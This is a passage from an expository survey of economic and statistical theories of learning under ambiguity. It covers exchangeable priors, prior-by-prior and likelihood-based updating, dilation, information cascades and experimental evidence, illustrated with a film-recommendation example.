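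| Bet | All 1/2 | One shared unknown marginal | Marginals may differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads on 1 and tails on 2 | 1/4 | 2/9 | 1/9 |
| Half that, half tails on 1 and heads on 2 | 1/4 | 2/9 | 2/9 |
| Heads on 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Half heads on 1, half tails on 2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| Half heads on 1, half tails on 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

If two coin tosses share the same unknown marginal, an equal mixture of a bet on heads on toss 1 and a bet on tails on toss 2 removes all the ambiguity, because a bias that lowers the chance of winning one bet raises the chance of winning the other by the same amount. If the marginals may differ, the chances of winning both bets can be low, and only an equal mixture of bets on heads and tails on the same toss removes the ambiguity.

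The first theorem assumes that mixing a bet with a reordered copy of itself never gains anything. This holds exactly when every prior in the decision-maker's set is exchangeable, so that the set has the form

{ ∫ ℓ^∞ dμ(ℓ) : μ in M }.

She is certain that the same marginal applies to everybody, but she is unsure which one and has several opinions about it. The fixed ambiguous urn fits this description.

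The second theorem drops that assumption and allows people to differ. Its main axiom, Orthogonal Independence, implies that mixing bets on different tosses, such as heads on toss 1 and tails on toss 2, gains nothing. The idea is that the poorly understood influences on one toss have nothing to do with those on another. Together with symmetry and a technical condition, this means that the value of a bet is an average of worst cases. In the leading example it is

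U(f) = ∫ [ min E_P[f] over P in L^∞ ] dμ(L).

L is a set of possible marginals, which for a coin is an interval, and L^∞ contains every independent model whose marginals all lie in L. People are indistinguishable because they all have the same interval, but each person's value may be anywhere in it. The single prior μ represents uncertainty about which interval is right. De Finetti's theorem is the case in which every interval is a single point.

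In the second model, a decision-maker who is concerned that tosses may differ always perceives ambiguity about each toss taken alone as well. If her bets on the first toss satisfy the Independence Axiom, all her preferences reduce to expected utility. The model also does not allow ambiguity about what the tosses have in common, since μ is a single prior. *De Finetti meets Ellsberg* (Epstein and Seo, 2014) combines the two theorems by allowing a set of priors over intervals, which lets a decision-maker value both kinds of mixture.

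Orthogonal Independence still rules out some worries. If she knows that exactly one toss is biased towards heads but not which one, mixing a bet on tails on toss 1 with a bet on tails on toss 2 protects her, which violates the axiom. *Exchangeable capacities, parameters and incomplete theories* (Epstein and Seo, 2015) gives a further version of the model that adds ambiguity about how outcomes are correlated.

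The 2015 paper also shows how an interval can come from a theory instead of a feeling. Two firms can enter each of many markets. Entry costs each firm a random amount between 0 and 1, which policymakers cannot see. A firm that enters receives √η if the other firm enters too and nothing otherwise. Staying out together is always an equilibrium, meaning that neither firm would gain by changing its choice alone. Entering together is also an equilibrium if both costs are at most √η, which has probability η. If η is 0.36, the probability that both firms enter a given market can be anything from 0 to 0.36, because the theory doesn't determine which equilibrium they will settle on. The theory also gives no reason to expect the same choice in every market.

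### Learning which interval is right

To update μ, the decision-maker needs the probability of the data given an interval, and an interval doesn't supply one. If the marginal of a like is somewhere between 0.4 and 0.8, every number in between has a claim to be the probability of the next like. In the overview, Epstein and Seo have her choose weights λ_I over each interval *I* and average. The probability of a particular record with *k* likes among *n* users is then

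∫ q^k (1 − q)^(n−k) dλ_I(q),

and she applies Bayes' rule to μ as usual. Two people may choose different weights, just as they may choose different priors.

In the film example, suppose low appeal means a marginal of 1/3 and high appeal means an interval from 3/5 to 1. Each has a prior probability of 1/2, and the weights over the interval are uniform. After 60 likes from 100 users, the odds in favor of high appeal are about 400,000 to 1. The platform then values the aggressive recommendation at close to 4/5, its expected payoff when the next user has marginal 3/5. Even a thousand likes in a row would not raise that value above 4/5, because the platform never tries to learn where in the interval the next user falls. The platform does better than the benchmark decision only because it has put a prior on low and high appeal.

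The weights also determine what a sample seems to show about differences between people. Suppose a narrow interval from 0.5 to 0.7 and a wide one from 0.4 to 0.8 start out equally probable, and the share of likes settles at 0.6. With uniform weights, the probability of the narrow interval rises to 2/3 and stays there. Epstein and Seo call this a shift towards the more precise hypothesis. If the weights on the wide interval instead form a triangle that peaks at 0.6, the probability returns to 1/2. The data are the same in both cases, so the shift comes from the choice of weights and is not evidence that people are alike.

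Epstein and Seo keep exchangeability and weaken *dynamic consistency* to make this updating rule coherent. Dynamic consistency requires that if a decision maker would prefer one act to another after every possible record, she also prefers it beforehand. *Consequentialism* requires that once she has seen a record, she ignores what her acts would have yielded under other records. In the overview, Epstein and Seo report a theorem that these two attractive requirements cannot both hold alongside exchangeability and some mild conditions unless preferences reduce to expected utility. Epstein and Schneider's 2007 model gives up exchangeability instead, which is reasonable when draws arrive in a meaningful order.

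The weaker condition covers only acts whose payoffs depend on people outside the sample, so each person provides either evidence or a payoff, but not both. A platform that surveys 100 users and then sets a policy for everyone else meets this restriction. If the platform both learns and earns from each recommendation, the result no longer guarantees that its plans are consistent.

### Is the caution rational?

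Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein attacked the economic literature on ambiguity in *The Ambiguity Aversion Literature* (2009). They argued that anyone who defends Ellsberg's choices as rational must also defend behaviour that most economists find absurd, such as paying to avoid free information.

For example, suppose an urn holds 90 balls, of which 30 are red and the other 60 are black or yellow in unknown proportions. A bet on black or yellow wins with probability 2/3, while a bet on red or yellow wins with a probability between 1/3 and 1, so a person who follows the worst-case rule bets on black or yellow. Now suppose she will learn whether the drawn ball is yellow before she chooses between red and black, and that yellow wins in either case. If the ball isn't yellow and she applies Bayes' rule to every possible composition, the probability of red is at least 1/3, while the probability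 of black could be 0. She therefore picks red, which leaves her with the bet on red or yellow that she had rejected. If she foresees this, she would rather not learn whether the ball is yellow.

Al-Najjar and Weinstein also argued that sets of priors should not be called beliefs, because the literature had no useful account of how to update them. They thought that Ellsberg's choices come from a habit that serves people well when someone else can manipulate the odds, but that people misapply in the laboratory. This could explain wariness of the administrators who refill the urns. It explains wariness about the growth regressions less well, because nobody chooses a country's growth rate to defeat the analyst.

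Several replies appeared in the same journal. Itzhak Gilboa, Andrew Postlewaite and David Schmeidler argued that rationality requires beliefs to be justified as well as consistent, and that it is more rational to admit having too little information to support a prior than to invent one. Marciano Siniscalchi defended people who foresee that their preferences will change and plan around it. For them, declining information can be a sensible precaution.

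The objection about free information is weak against Epstein and Seo when a platform samples first and acts later. Under their updating rule, the value of any act that concerns only future people equals the average of its values after each possible record, weighted by the probabilities the decision-maker uses for updating. Choosing after seeing the record therefore cannot lower the value she expects, as Good showed for Bayesians. The objection that there is no useful account of updating does not apply here either.

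A Bayesian can still object that the platform averages over each interval when it learns from data but assumes the worst value in the same interval when it acts. If the platform is willing to choose weights for updating, it needs a reason not to use them for decisions too. Epstein and Seo acknowledge that their conditions do not restrict how the probabilities used for updating relate to those behind the bets.

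### What people do in the laboratory

Epstein and Seo offer their model mainly as advice for thoughtful people, so an experiment cannot refute it. But their argument starts from choices that are supposed to seem reasonable, and experimenters can check whether people make similar ones.

Epstein and Halevy (2019), in *Hard-to-Interpret Signals*, tested how people respond to evidence when they don't know how closely it is tied to what they are betting on. Subjects in Toronto bet on the colour of a ball drawn from an urn that was equally likely to hold nine red balls and one black or one red and nine black. They stated what known chance of winning they would value as much as the bet. They then gave a new answer for each colour that might be drawn from a second urn, which held the same ten balls plus equal numbers of red and black balls.

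For 68 subjects, the experimenters added five balls of each colour, so a red draw raised the probability of red from 0.50 to 0.66. The other 86 knew only that the number added was either 0 or 45. A red draw would raise the probability to 0.82 if it was 0 and to 0.53 if it was 45. Whatever probabilities a Bayesian assigns to 0 and 45, her valuation before the draw should equal the average of her valuations after a red and a black draw.

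Of the subjects with the known signal, 47% came within 2.5 percentage points of this standard, compared with 31% of those with the ambiguous one. Some of the others had plainly made mistakes, such as lowering their valuation after good news. Among the 92 subjects without such errors, the shares were 64% and 40%. So ambiguity about the signal did push people away from Bayesian behaviour, but not in one direction:

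| Subjects without errors | Known signal (44) | Ambiguous signal (48) |
|---|---|---|
| Average after the signal is lower (aversion) | 14% | 27% |
| About equal (Bayesian) | 64% | 40% |
| Average after the signal is higher (affinity) | 23% | 33% |

Affinity for the ambiguous signal was at least as common as aversion to it. Worst-case reasoning about signals predicts aversion but, on its own, does not explain affinity. The result supports the claim that people treat unclear evidence differently from evidence of known quality, but it gives much weaker support to the worst-case rule as a description of how they treat it.

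The same two economists examined bets on pairs of urns in *Ambiguous Correlation* (2019). They found choices that reflected a lack of confidence in how the two draws were related, which is separate from ambiguity about a single urn. The result bears more directly on people who may differ in unknown ways, although the subjects did not learn from a sample.

Othon Moreno and Yaroslav Rosokha studied learning in a 2016 experiment with repeated draws from urns of fixed composition. Subjects updated much as Bayes' rule prescribes when they knew the chances of the possible compositions, but gave too much weight to new draws when they didn't. Epstein and Schneider's comparison of the risky urn with the fixed ambiguous urn also predicts a difference between the two cases, but in how much people will stake on a bet rather than in whether they overreact.

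More recent results differ. Yucheng Liang found that people react too little to information from sources of uncertain accuracy, especially when the news is good. Denis Shishkin and Pietro Ortoleva gave people information that might or might not be truthful, depending on a draw from an ambiguous urn. On average, this did not change how ambiguity-averse people valued a bet with known odds, although standard models imply that they should value it less.

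None of these experiments asked subjects to choose between the risky urn and the refilled urns after seeing the same long record of draws from each. That choice distinguishes between people who expect to learn everything relevant from a sample and people who do not, and Epstein and Schneider's case for it still relies on the thought experiment.

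## Updating every model and discarding none

Before Epstein and Schneider's observer applies Bayes' rule to the refilled urns, she discards the explanations that fit the record badly. *Prior-by-prior updating*, also called full Bayesian updating, omits that step. According to Cheng, it is the most common rule in economic models of learning under ambiguity. The decision-maker applies Bayes' rule to every model P in her initial set 𝒫 and keeps all the results. If E is the observed record, her revised set is

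{ P(· | E) : P in 𝒫 }, where P(A | E) = P(A and E) / P(E).

After the data E are observed, the probability of an event A ranges from the lowest P(A | E) to the highest. The worst-case rule values each act by its lowest conditional expected payoff.

The uniform prior and the sceptic's prior from the earlier example form a small set of this kind. Their forecasts start far apart. After 60 likes from 100 users, the platform still has both priors, but their forecasts nearly agree.

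### Reasons for keeping every model

Walley defended the rule with conditional bets. Suppose a ticket pays 1 if user 2 likes the film, and the seller refunds the price if user 1 dislikes it. The fair price is 2/3 under the uniform prior and 2/11 (about 0.18) under the sceptic's, so a manager who wants to avoid an expected loss under either prior will pay at most 2/11.

If user 1 likes the film, the ticket becomes an ordinary bet on user 2, and prior-by-prior updating still values it at 0.18. Someone who dropped the sceptic's prior, because it gave the first like a probability of only 1/10, would now pay 0.67. Before learning that user 1 liked the film, she would have refused the ticket at that price, although its terms already covered this case. Walley's theory of *coherence* requires a person's prices for different bets to fit together. If the probability of the record has a positive lower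 bound over the set, the only coherent option is to condition every model. Augustin and Schollmeyer (2021), in *On Focusing, Soft and Strong Revision of Choquet Capacities*, note that rules which discard models for poor fit are not coherent.

In 2002 Cesaltina Pires derived the same rule from preferences. Suppose a person who has seen E would find act *f* as good as a sure payoff *x*. Under Pires's axiom, that person must be indifferent beforehand between *x* for certain and an act that pays what *f* pays if E occurs and *x* if it doesn't. Under the worst-case rule, the lowest value of P(E) × (E_P[*f* | E] − *x*) over the set must then be zero. Since every P(E) is positive, *x* must equal the lowest conditional expected payoff of *f*, which is the value prior-by-prior updating gives. The axiom is weaker than dynamic consistency because it covers only acts that pay a fixed amount outside E.

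A more intuitive principle is not to drop a model merely because another fits better. Poor fit is a matter of degree, and in most samples the true model fits worse than some rival that happens to match the sample's random variation.

How widely this principle applies depends on what the data are for. Augustin and Schollmeyer use Didier Dubois and Henri Prade's distinction between *focusing* and *revision*. A doctor who knows how common a disease is among people with various symptoms is focusing when she uses a patient's cough to pick out the statistics that apply to that patient. The cough gives her little reason to doubt the statistics. Prior-by-prior updating treats all data this way. A platform that collects a thousand responses to find out which of its models is right is attempting revision, so the analogy with the patient gives it little reason to keep every model.

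Adam Grove and Joseph Halpern questioned in 1998 whether conditioning is the natural rule for sets of distributions. Bas van Fraassen had shown that a few simple requirements single out Bayes' rule for a single distribution, but Grove and Halpern found that these requirements fall far short of doing so for a set. They needed a much longer list of axioms, which they thought less compelling, to single out the rule of conditioning every member. They also described other updating methods that become available if any one of those axioms is dropped. Someone persuaded by Walley's bets may still accept the rule, but can't defend it as just Bayes' rule applied to more than one distribution.

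### Sets that never narrow

In the film example, every model treats users as independent, so prior-by-prior updating never narrows the set and the platform stays with the benchmark decision. Cheng extends the benchmark to outcomes that depend on one another, where it is the worst-case choice after conditioning every model. A rule that discards models must improve on that choice to justify discarding them.

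A set can also fail to narrow even though every model in it is updated. Suppose that all users have marginal 1/3 or all have marginal 3/5, and that the platform allows any prior probability of the higher value strictly between 0 and 1. After 60 likes from 100 users, the record is about 2.8 million times as probable under the higher value. A model that started at 1/2 now gives the higher value a probability of almost 1. One that started at 1 in 2.8 million has only reached 1/2, and one that started at 1 in a trillion still gives it a probability of about 3 in a million. Because the set includes models that started arbitrarily close to 0 or 1, the range still runs from 0 to 1, and will after any finite number of responses. Statisticians call this *inertia*. Ruobin Gong and Xiao-Li Meng (2021), in *Judicious Judgment Meets Unsettling Updating*, proved that prior-by-prior updating cannot narrow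 the range without prior information, however strong the data.

The usual remedy is to leave out extreme priors. If the platform gives the higher value a prior probability between 1% and 99%, the same 100 responses raise it to at least 0.99996 under every model. Augustin and Schollmeyer also mention a model that Walley proposed in 1996 for outcomes that fall into categories. It gives each prior the weight of *s* imaginary observations but lets them be any mixture of likes and dislikes. After *k* likes from *n* users, the forecasts for the next user run from

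*k*/(*n* + *s*) to (*k* + *s*)/(*n* + *s*).

With *s* = 2, the range is 0 to 1 before any data and 0.588 to 0.608 after 60 likes from 100 users. The platform can start with the widest possible range and still learn, because the data soon outweigh every prior in the set. But someone has to choose *s*. Every prior in the set also treats users as exchangeable, so Walley's remedy removes inertia but doesn't help when later users may not resemble earlier ones.

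### Intervals that widen whatever happens

Prior-by-prior updating can also make a precise forecast vague. In *Constriction for sets of probabilities*, Caprio and Seidenfeld (2023) give an example in which somebody tosses a fair coin twice and the tosses may influence each other in an unknown way. Before the first toss, every model gives each toss a probability of 1/2 of coming up heads, but the probability *p* that both do can be anything from 0 to 1/2. After heads on the first toss, the probability of heads on the second is 2*p*, and after tails it is 1 − 2*p*. Either way, it can be anything from 0 to 1. The interval widens whichever result occurs, which is called *dilation*.

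The first toss carries information about the second, but the observer doesn't know how to interpret it. This hardly matters before she looks, because any value of *p* that makes heads more likely after heads makes it less likely after tails, and the two cases average to 1/2. Once she sees the result, only one case remains, and she doesn't know how much it should raise or lower the probability of heads on the second toss. If she knew that *p* was between 0.2 and 0.3, the interval for that probability would widen only to 0.4 to 0.6.

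Under the worst-case rule, she values a ticket that pays 1 for heads on the second toss at 0.50 before the first toss and at 0 after it. She would then swap the ticket for a sure 0.10 whatever the first toss showed, so she has reason not to look at it. Al-Najjar and Weinstein's complaint about people who pay to avoid free information applies fully here. A defender can answer that the wide interval accurately reflects how little she knows about the link between the tosses, and that averaging to get the earlier 1/2 hid this ignorance. That is a fair account of her beliefs, but the swap for 0.10 still looks unwise.

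Lim (2026), in *Partially Identified Ambiguity*, shows the same phenomenon when a policy-maker uses a study of one population to decide for another. The policy's effect in the study population is −2 or 2, with equal probability, and its effect in the target population is within 1 of that. The policy-maker also believes that the expected effect in the target population is zero, so before the study, committing to approve the policy is worth 0 under every model.

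Suppose the study indicates the right sign with probability 0.9. After a bad result, the expected effect in the target population lies between −2.4 and −0.8, and after a good result it lies between 0.8 and 2.4. The worst values, −2.4 and 0.8, average to −0.8, so the commitment to approve now looks like a loss, although the policy has not changed. The worst model after a bad result has large effects in the target population, while the worst model after a good result has small effects, and no model in the set has both. If the policy-maker drops her belief in a zero expected effect, the valuations before and after the study agree at −1. Lim argues that people should take the worst case separately after each result only if their set of priors has a structure that ensures this agreement.

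The law of total probability limits how misleading prior-by-prior updating can be. Under this law, a model's probability for an event before an experiment is the average of its probabilities after the possible results. The model that gives the event its lowest initial probability must therefore give it a probability no higher than that after at least one result, so the bottom of the interval cannot rise after every result. By the same reasoning, the top cannot fall after every result. Caprio and Seidenfeld conclude that if the updating conditions every model, no experiment with finitely many results is certain to narrow an interval. Particular results can narrow it, as the 60 likes did.

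Gong and Meng connect failures of this averaging to Simpson's paradox. Suppose a platform tests two trailers for a film. Among keen viewers, 90% like the film after trailer A and 80% after trailer B. Among casual viewers, the figures are 40% and 30%. If nine in ten viewers of A are casual and nine in ten viewers of B are keen, the overall figures are 45% for A and 75% for B, so A does worse overall even though it does better in both groups.

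Suppose a manager uses the overall figures to price bets on what a new viewer would do after each trailer. She would trade a ticket on A plus almost 0.30 in cash for a ticket on B. Then she learns whether the viewer is keen or casual. Either way, she now values the ticket on A at 0.10 more than the ticket on B, so she pays almost 0.10 to swap back. She has lost nearly 0.40 and holds the ticket she began with. Gong and Meng proved that Simpson's paradox is equivalent to using a pair of rules for combining groups that leads to such a *sure loss*.

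Prior-by-prior updating avoids this problem. Within any one model, the new viewer's probability of being keen is the same whichever trailer the platform shows, and A's forecast is ten percentage points higher than B's at every value of that probability. If the manager doesn't know the mix of viewers, her forecast ranges from 0.40 to 0.90 for A and from 0.30 to 0.80 for B. These ranges overlap widely, but A has the higher forecast in every model.

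### Signals of unknown precision

Since independence blocks all learning within a model, economists often add a prior over something that people share. For the film, the platform could give low appeal a prior probability of 1/2 and, as before, leave open the pattern of marginals under high appeal. Updating a model on the record now revises the probability of low appeal, but some models give absurd results. Suppose 999 of 1,000 users like the film. One high-appeal pattern assigns marginal 1 to the user who disliked it, so the record has probability zero under that pattern. In the model with this pattern, the probability of low appeal therefore rises to 1. Prior-by-prior updating keeps this model along with the others, and the platform continues to recommend the film mildly.

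Reshidi, Thereze and Zhang (2025), in *Asymptotic Learning with Ambiguous Information*, studied the problem for sources of information whose precision is ambiguous. In one version, critics score a film, and each score x_i equals the film's quality θ plus normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ_i. No critic is biased, but some are more reliable than others, and the platform knows only that every σ_i lies between 1 and 2.

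For a given assignment of standard deviations and a flat prior over θ, Bayes' rule gives a normal posterior with mean

*m* = Σ w_i x_i / Σ w_i, where w_i = 1/σ_i².

As scores accumulate, the posterior tightens around *m*. But *m* depends on the assignment, and the set contains every assignment. *m* is highest when each score above it has the full weight of 1 and each score below it has the minimum weight of 1/4, because adding weight to a score raises *m* only if that score is above *m*.

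Suppose every critic in fact has standard deviation 1, and measure scores from the true quality. The weighted average then settles where the scores above it, at full weight, balance those below it, at a quarter of the weight. This happens at about 0.55. Roughly 29% of scores lie above that point. Per critic, they contribute 0.343 to the total and the other scores contribute −0.343, so the weighted average is

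(0.343 − 0.343/4) / (0.291 + 0.709/4) = 0.257/0.468, or about 0.55.

By symmetry, the lowest possible average is −0.55. With enough scores, the posterior under each model puts practically all its weight near one value of the film's quality, but across models these values fill an interval of width 1.1. Any ordinary prior over θ gives the same limits, because its influence fades as scores accumulate. Reshidi and colleagues report the same pattern for prior-by-prior updating in general, with posteriors that approach certainty about different states and states that form an interval.

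The table gives the distance between the truth and each limit when the lower bound and the true standard deviation are both 1.

| Upper bound on the standard deviation | Distance from the truth to each limit |
|---|---|
| 1.1 | 0.08 |
| 1.5 | 0.32 |
| 2 | 0.55 |
| 10 | 1.72 |

An investor might learn from analysts about a project whose true return is 0.4, with bounds of 1 and 2. Even after a million reports, the worst case is −0.15, so the investor would still turn the project down. Because this example is symmetric, the middle of the interval is correct, and someone who only had to estimate θ, with equal penalties for guessing too high and too low, would get it right. But Reshidi and colleagues find that in general the worst-case estimate is wrong even in the limit, and that a little ambiguity may produce large errors.

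The extreme assignments are hard to believe. In the one that leads to 0.55, every precise critic scored the film above its quality and every imprecise critic scored it below. Under any assignment, each score is equally likely to fall above or below the true quality, so an assignment chosen in advance would match the scores this way with probability 1 in 2^N, or about 1 in 10^30 for 100 critics. A defender can say that some assignment is bound to match, and that the decision-maker had no reason to exclude this one before she saw the scores. But she picks it out only after seeing which scores were high, and the rule gives her no way to take this into account.

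### What the plain average can do

Cheng replies that the critics' plain average is enough to find the state. Every score has mean θ whatever its standard deviation, so the unweighted average converges to θ under every assignment in the set. Cheng's *sample mean method* keeps the states within a chosen distance of that average. With standard deviations of at most 2, the standard error of the average is at most 2/√N. After 10,000 scores it is at most 0.02, while the prior-by-prior interval still extends about 0.55 in each direction. The unweighted average wastes some information if the critics differ in reliability, but it doesn't require knowing which are reliable.

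The comparison matters for theories of asset prices. In a 2008 model by Epstein and Schneider, an investor receives a news report of ambiguous precision about a future dividend, and the ambiguity affects the asset's equilibrium price. Cheng argues in the 2022 version of the paper that this effect disappears as reports accumulate if investors use the sample mean, but persists if they update prior by prior. So a lasting effect of poor information on prices may depend as much on the assumed updating rule as on the quality of the news.

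Cheng's result needs all signals to have the same mean, as Cheng acknowledges. If each critic may also be biased by up to 0.3 in either direction, the platform learns θ plus the average bias from 10,000 scores, and θ could be 0.3 higher or lower than that sum. For likes and dislikes, the assumption rules out any difference between users' marginal distributions, because the mean of the outcome is the probability of a like. Cheng's reply works for critics who differ only in how noisy they are, but it does not let the platform learn how its users may differ in what they like.

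In other cases, prior-by-prior updating alone removes ambiguity. Massimo Marinacci showed in 2002 that ambiguity fades when someone repeatedly draws, with replacement, from a single urn of unknown composition. *Learning from ambiguous and misspecified models* (Marinacci and Massari, 2019) extended the result to many other settings in which a person has several priors over one set of models. Ambiguity fades if the evidence comes to favour models that all make the same predictions, even if none of them is true. A single urn meets this condition because, for a given composition, every prior gives each draw the same probability. A long record of draws then moves all the priors towards the same composition, as long as the set has no inertia.

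With the refilled urns, every prior gives the coin ball a probability of exactly 1/2 of being black, but the models differ in how likely a black draw is given the coin ball's color. Suppose 65% of a very long run of draws are black, which is possible only if the coin ball is black. In one model in the set, every administrator added three black balls, so the urns are 60% black if the coin ball is white and 80% black if it is black. Since 65% is much closer to 60%, Bayes' rule makes white almost certain. In another, every administrator added one black ball, so the percentages are 20% and 40%, and black becomes almost certain. Neither model fits the record, but prior-by-prior updating retains both. The observer's probability that the coin ball is black therefore widens from 1/2 to a range from 0 to 1, even though the draws show that the ball is black.

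### Learning from other people's choices

People often see what others chose but not the evidence behind it. Economists have long studied *information cascades*, in which people ignore their own evidence and copy those who chose before them. In the standard theory, whether a cascade forms depends on the statistical properties of people's private signals. Chen (2026), in *Sequential Learning under Informational Ambiguity*, examined what happens when people don't know how informative others' signals are, update prior by prior, and use the worst-case rule.

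Suppose a diner has a private signal that favours restaurant B by odds of 2 to 1, and three earlier diners, each with a private signal, all chose restaurant A. Their signals may have been as good as hers or worthless. If they were worthless, A is better with probability 1/3. If each was worth 2 to 1, the odds on A are 8 to 1 before she counts her own signal and 4 to 1 after, so B is better with probability 1/5. Judging each restaurant by its worst case, she chooses A, because its lowest probability of being better is 1/3 and B's is 1/5. Chen explains in a poster on an earlier version of the paper that leaving the crowd becomes riskier as the crowd grows, because it may mean going against everyone else's signals, whereas following it never means going against more than one's own.

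Chen finds that with enough ambiguity, cascades occur with probability 1 whatever the true signals are like. If there is a limit to how strong a private signal can be, even minimal ambiguity can start a cascade where the standard theory predicts none. If signals can be arbitrarily strong, people would eventually find the right answer if they knew the signals' quality, but minimal ambiguity can lead them to settle on the wrong one.

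In a supplemental appendix, Chen adds a case with several possible actions, in which people consider every signal distribution possible. They end up choosing the action with the highest minimum payoff regardless of their private signals, much as the platform keeps recommending mildly. Chen also examines smaller sets of models when signals can be arbitrarily strong but rarely are. A group that considers even one model in which very strong signals are more common than they really are has a positive probability of settling permanently on the wrong action, even if it also considers the true model.

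## Keeping the models that fit the data best

An observer who updates prior by prior keeps every model, however badly it fits the data. With a likelihood-based rule, she compares how probable the data were under each model, discards the models that fit poorly, and applies Bayes' rule to the rest.

### Three ways to discard models

Gilboa and Schmeidler (1993), in *Updating Ambiguous Beliefs*, defined *maximum likelihood updating* for sets of priors. If E is the record and 𝒫 the initial set, the decision-maker keeps only the models under which E was most probable:

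𝒫*(E) = { P in 𝒫 : P(E) ≥ Q(E) for every Q in 𝒫 }.

The rule can lead to extreme conclusions in small samples. Suppose the platform knows that all users share the same marginal, which could be anything from 0 to 1. If the first user likes the film, the rule keeps only the model with marginal 1, and the platform becomes certain that everybody else will like it too.

*Likelihood-ratio updating*, the test that Epstein and Schneider built into their 2007 model, is more lenient. It keeps every model P for which

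P(E) ≥ α × max Q(E),

where the maximum runs over the whole set and the threshold α is above 0 and at most 1. With α = 1 this is maximum likelihood updating. With α = 1/10, and again a shared marginal, 60 likes from 100 users leave the marginals from 0.49 to 0.70, and 6,000 likes from 10,000 leave those from 0.59 to 0.61. In large samples, the rule amounts to an ordinary significance test that rejects the true marginal about 3% of the time. The decision-maker repeats the test on the full record whenever new data arrive, so a model she dropped earlier can come back.

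Cheng (2019), in *Relative Maximum Likelihood Updating of Ambiguous Beliefs*, proposed a third rule, which moves every model part of the way towards the best-fitting ones:

𝒫_α(E) = { αP + (1 − α)Q : P in 𝒫*(E), Q in 𝒫 }.

Here 𝒫 also includes all weighted mixtures of its members. With α = 0, the decision-maker applies Bayes' rule to every model in 𝒫, which is prior-by-prior updating. With α = 1, only the best-fitting models are kept and updated.

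Suppose a film is good with probability 0.6 and gets a favourable review. A platform considers it possible that the critic is right 90% of the time or 50% of the time, and also allows any mixture of the two. The favourable review had probability 0.58 if the critic is right 90% of the time and 0.50 if the critic is right 50% of the time. Under maximum likelihood updating, the platform assumes 90% accuracy and raises the probability that the film is good to 0.93. Under prior-by-prior updating, the lowest probability that the film is good stays at 0.60. Relative maximum likelihood updating with α = 1/2 raises that lowest probability to 0.78. A likelihood-ratio test with a threshold of 1/10 would discard nothing, because the ratio of 0.50 to 0.58 is about 0.86.

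If the film had started with a probability of only 0.4, the favourable review would have been more probable from the unreliable critic (0.50) than from the reliable one (0.42). Under maximum likelihood updating, the platform would then ignore the review. Someone who follows this rule trusts a source of unknown quality only when it confirms her opinion.

### What discarding achieves

These rules allow learning in cases where prior-by-prior updating does not. If the film has high appeal and 60 of 100 users like it, the record is more than 10^19 times as probable under the best high-appeal model as under the low-appeal model, (1/3)^∞. The rules therefore discard the low-appeal model, which leaves 3/5 as the lowest marginal. The platform then switches to the aggressive recommendation and gains at least 1/2 per user over the benchmark decision.

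The refilled urns give a similar result when 65% of draws are black. After 100 draws, the best explanation with a black unchanging ball fits the data about 5,600 times as well as the best one with a white unchanging ball. The observer can therefore drop the explanations that misled her under prior-by-prior updating.

Keeping the best-fitting models raises few objections if all the models are i.i.d. The likelihood of *k* likes among *n* users, θ^k (1 − θ)^(n−k), is highest at θ = *k*/*n*, so choosing by likelihood gives the same marginal as matching the observed share of likes.

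Maximum likelihood updating can also be derived from an axiom about preferences. Pires's axiom for prior-by-prior updating uses an act that pays a fixed amount if E does not happen. Gilboa and Schmeidler set that amount to the best prize available. If a person who has seen E is indifferent between act *f* and a sure payoff *x*, then before seeing E she must also be indifferent between two acts, one that gives *f* if E happens and one that gives *x* if E happens, where both give the best prize if E does not happen. When the prize is large enough, the worst model is the one that makes E most probable, because she misses the prize if E happens. Her value for *f* then depends only on the models that maximum likelihood updating keeps. Gilboa and Schmeidler call this attitude pessimistic because she judges *f* in light of the prize she has just missed.

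Their proof covers only some of the people who use the worst-case rule. Cheng gives a counterexample with three states and three models. One model splits its probability equally between states 1 and 3, another between states 2 and 3, and a uniform model among all three. The event E consists of states 1 and 2, and *f* pays 1 in state 1 and 0 in state 2. The uniform model makes E most probable, so *f* is worth 1/2 after E. But if the prize outside E is 1, *f* is worth 1/2 beforehand, while a sure payoff of 1/2 on E with the same prize outside is worth 2/3, contrary to the axiom. The two values become equal once the prize reaches 2. Cheng replaces "best" with "sufficiently good" in the axiom, which gives the first axioms for maximum likelihood updating that cover worst-case preferences in general, and then weakens them to obtain the intermediate rule.

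The axioms show that the rule produces an orderly pattern of choices, but not that the best-fitting model is likely to be true, because they don't refer to the process that generated the data. The same is true of later variants. *Updating confidence in beliefs* (Hill, 2022) axiomatises a family of rules in which people give up the beliefs they hold with least confidence. The family includes both extremes, but Hill's rule avoids the trouble they have with complete ignorance. In Suleymanov (2025), the decision-maker uses maximum likelihood to pick a new benchmark prior from a set of plausible ones, then applies Bayes' rule to that prior alone.

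### Where the likelihood-ratio rule settles

Epstein and Schneider went beyond preferences and proved a theorem about the long run. Recall that θ stands for what all the draws have in common, and 𝓛 for the set of likelihoods that might apply to any draw. Let φ(s) be the long-run share of outcome *s*. For each θ, define

H(θ) = max Σ φ(s) log ℓ_s(s | θ),

where the maximum allows a different likelihood ℓ_s from 𝓛 for each outcome. H(θ) is therefore the average log-probability per draw when the observer explains every outcome by the likelihood that suits it best.

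Suppose θ has finitely many possible values and every likelihood gives every outcome a positive probability. The theorem has four further conditions:

1. The share of each outcome converges with probability 1.
2. A single value, θ*, has the highest H.
3. At least one prior in the initial set gives θ* a positive probability.
4. Some fixed number κ > 0 exists such that every prior gives θ* either probability 0 or at least κ.

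Then the probability of θ* tends to 1 uniformly across all posteriors that pass the likelihood-ratio test. The fourth condition rules out the inertia caused by priors arbitrarily close to zero.

The result holds for any threshold above zero and doesn't require the data to be i.i.d. But θ* is defined as the value with the best explanation in hindsight. The theorem doesn't establish that θ* is the true value, and in the film example it need not be.

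### The film with low appeal

Suppose the film has low appeal and 10 of 30 users like it. The true model gives this record a probability of (1/3)^10 × (2/3)^20. Cheng compares it with a high-appeal model made to fit the record, which assigns marginal 1 to each user who liked the film and 3/5 to each user who did not. Every like then has probability 1 and every dislike has probability 2/5. Per user, the fitted model scores

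0.4^(2/3), about 0.543,

against (1/3)^(1/3) × (2/3)^(2/3), about 0.529, for the truth.

The advantage is under 3% per user, but it compounds. The fitted model's likelihood is about 2 times the true model's after 30 users and 2,200 times after 300. Maximum likelihood updating removes the true model, which leaves 3/5 as the lowest marginal. The platform now expects at least 4/5 per user from the aggressive recommendation and adopts it, but it earns 0. It would have earned 1/6 by ignoring the data.

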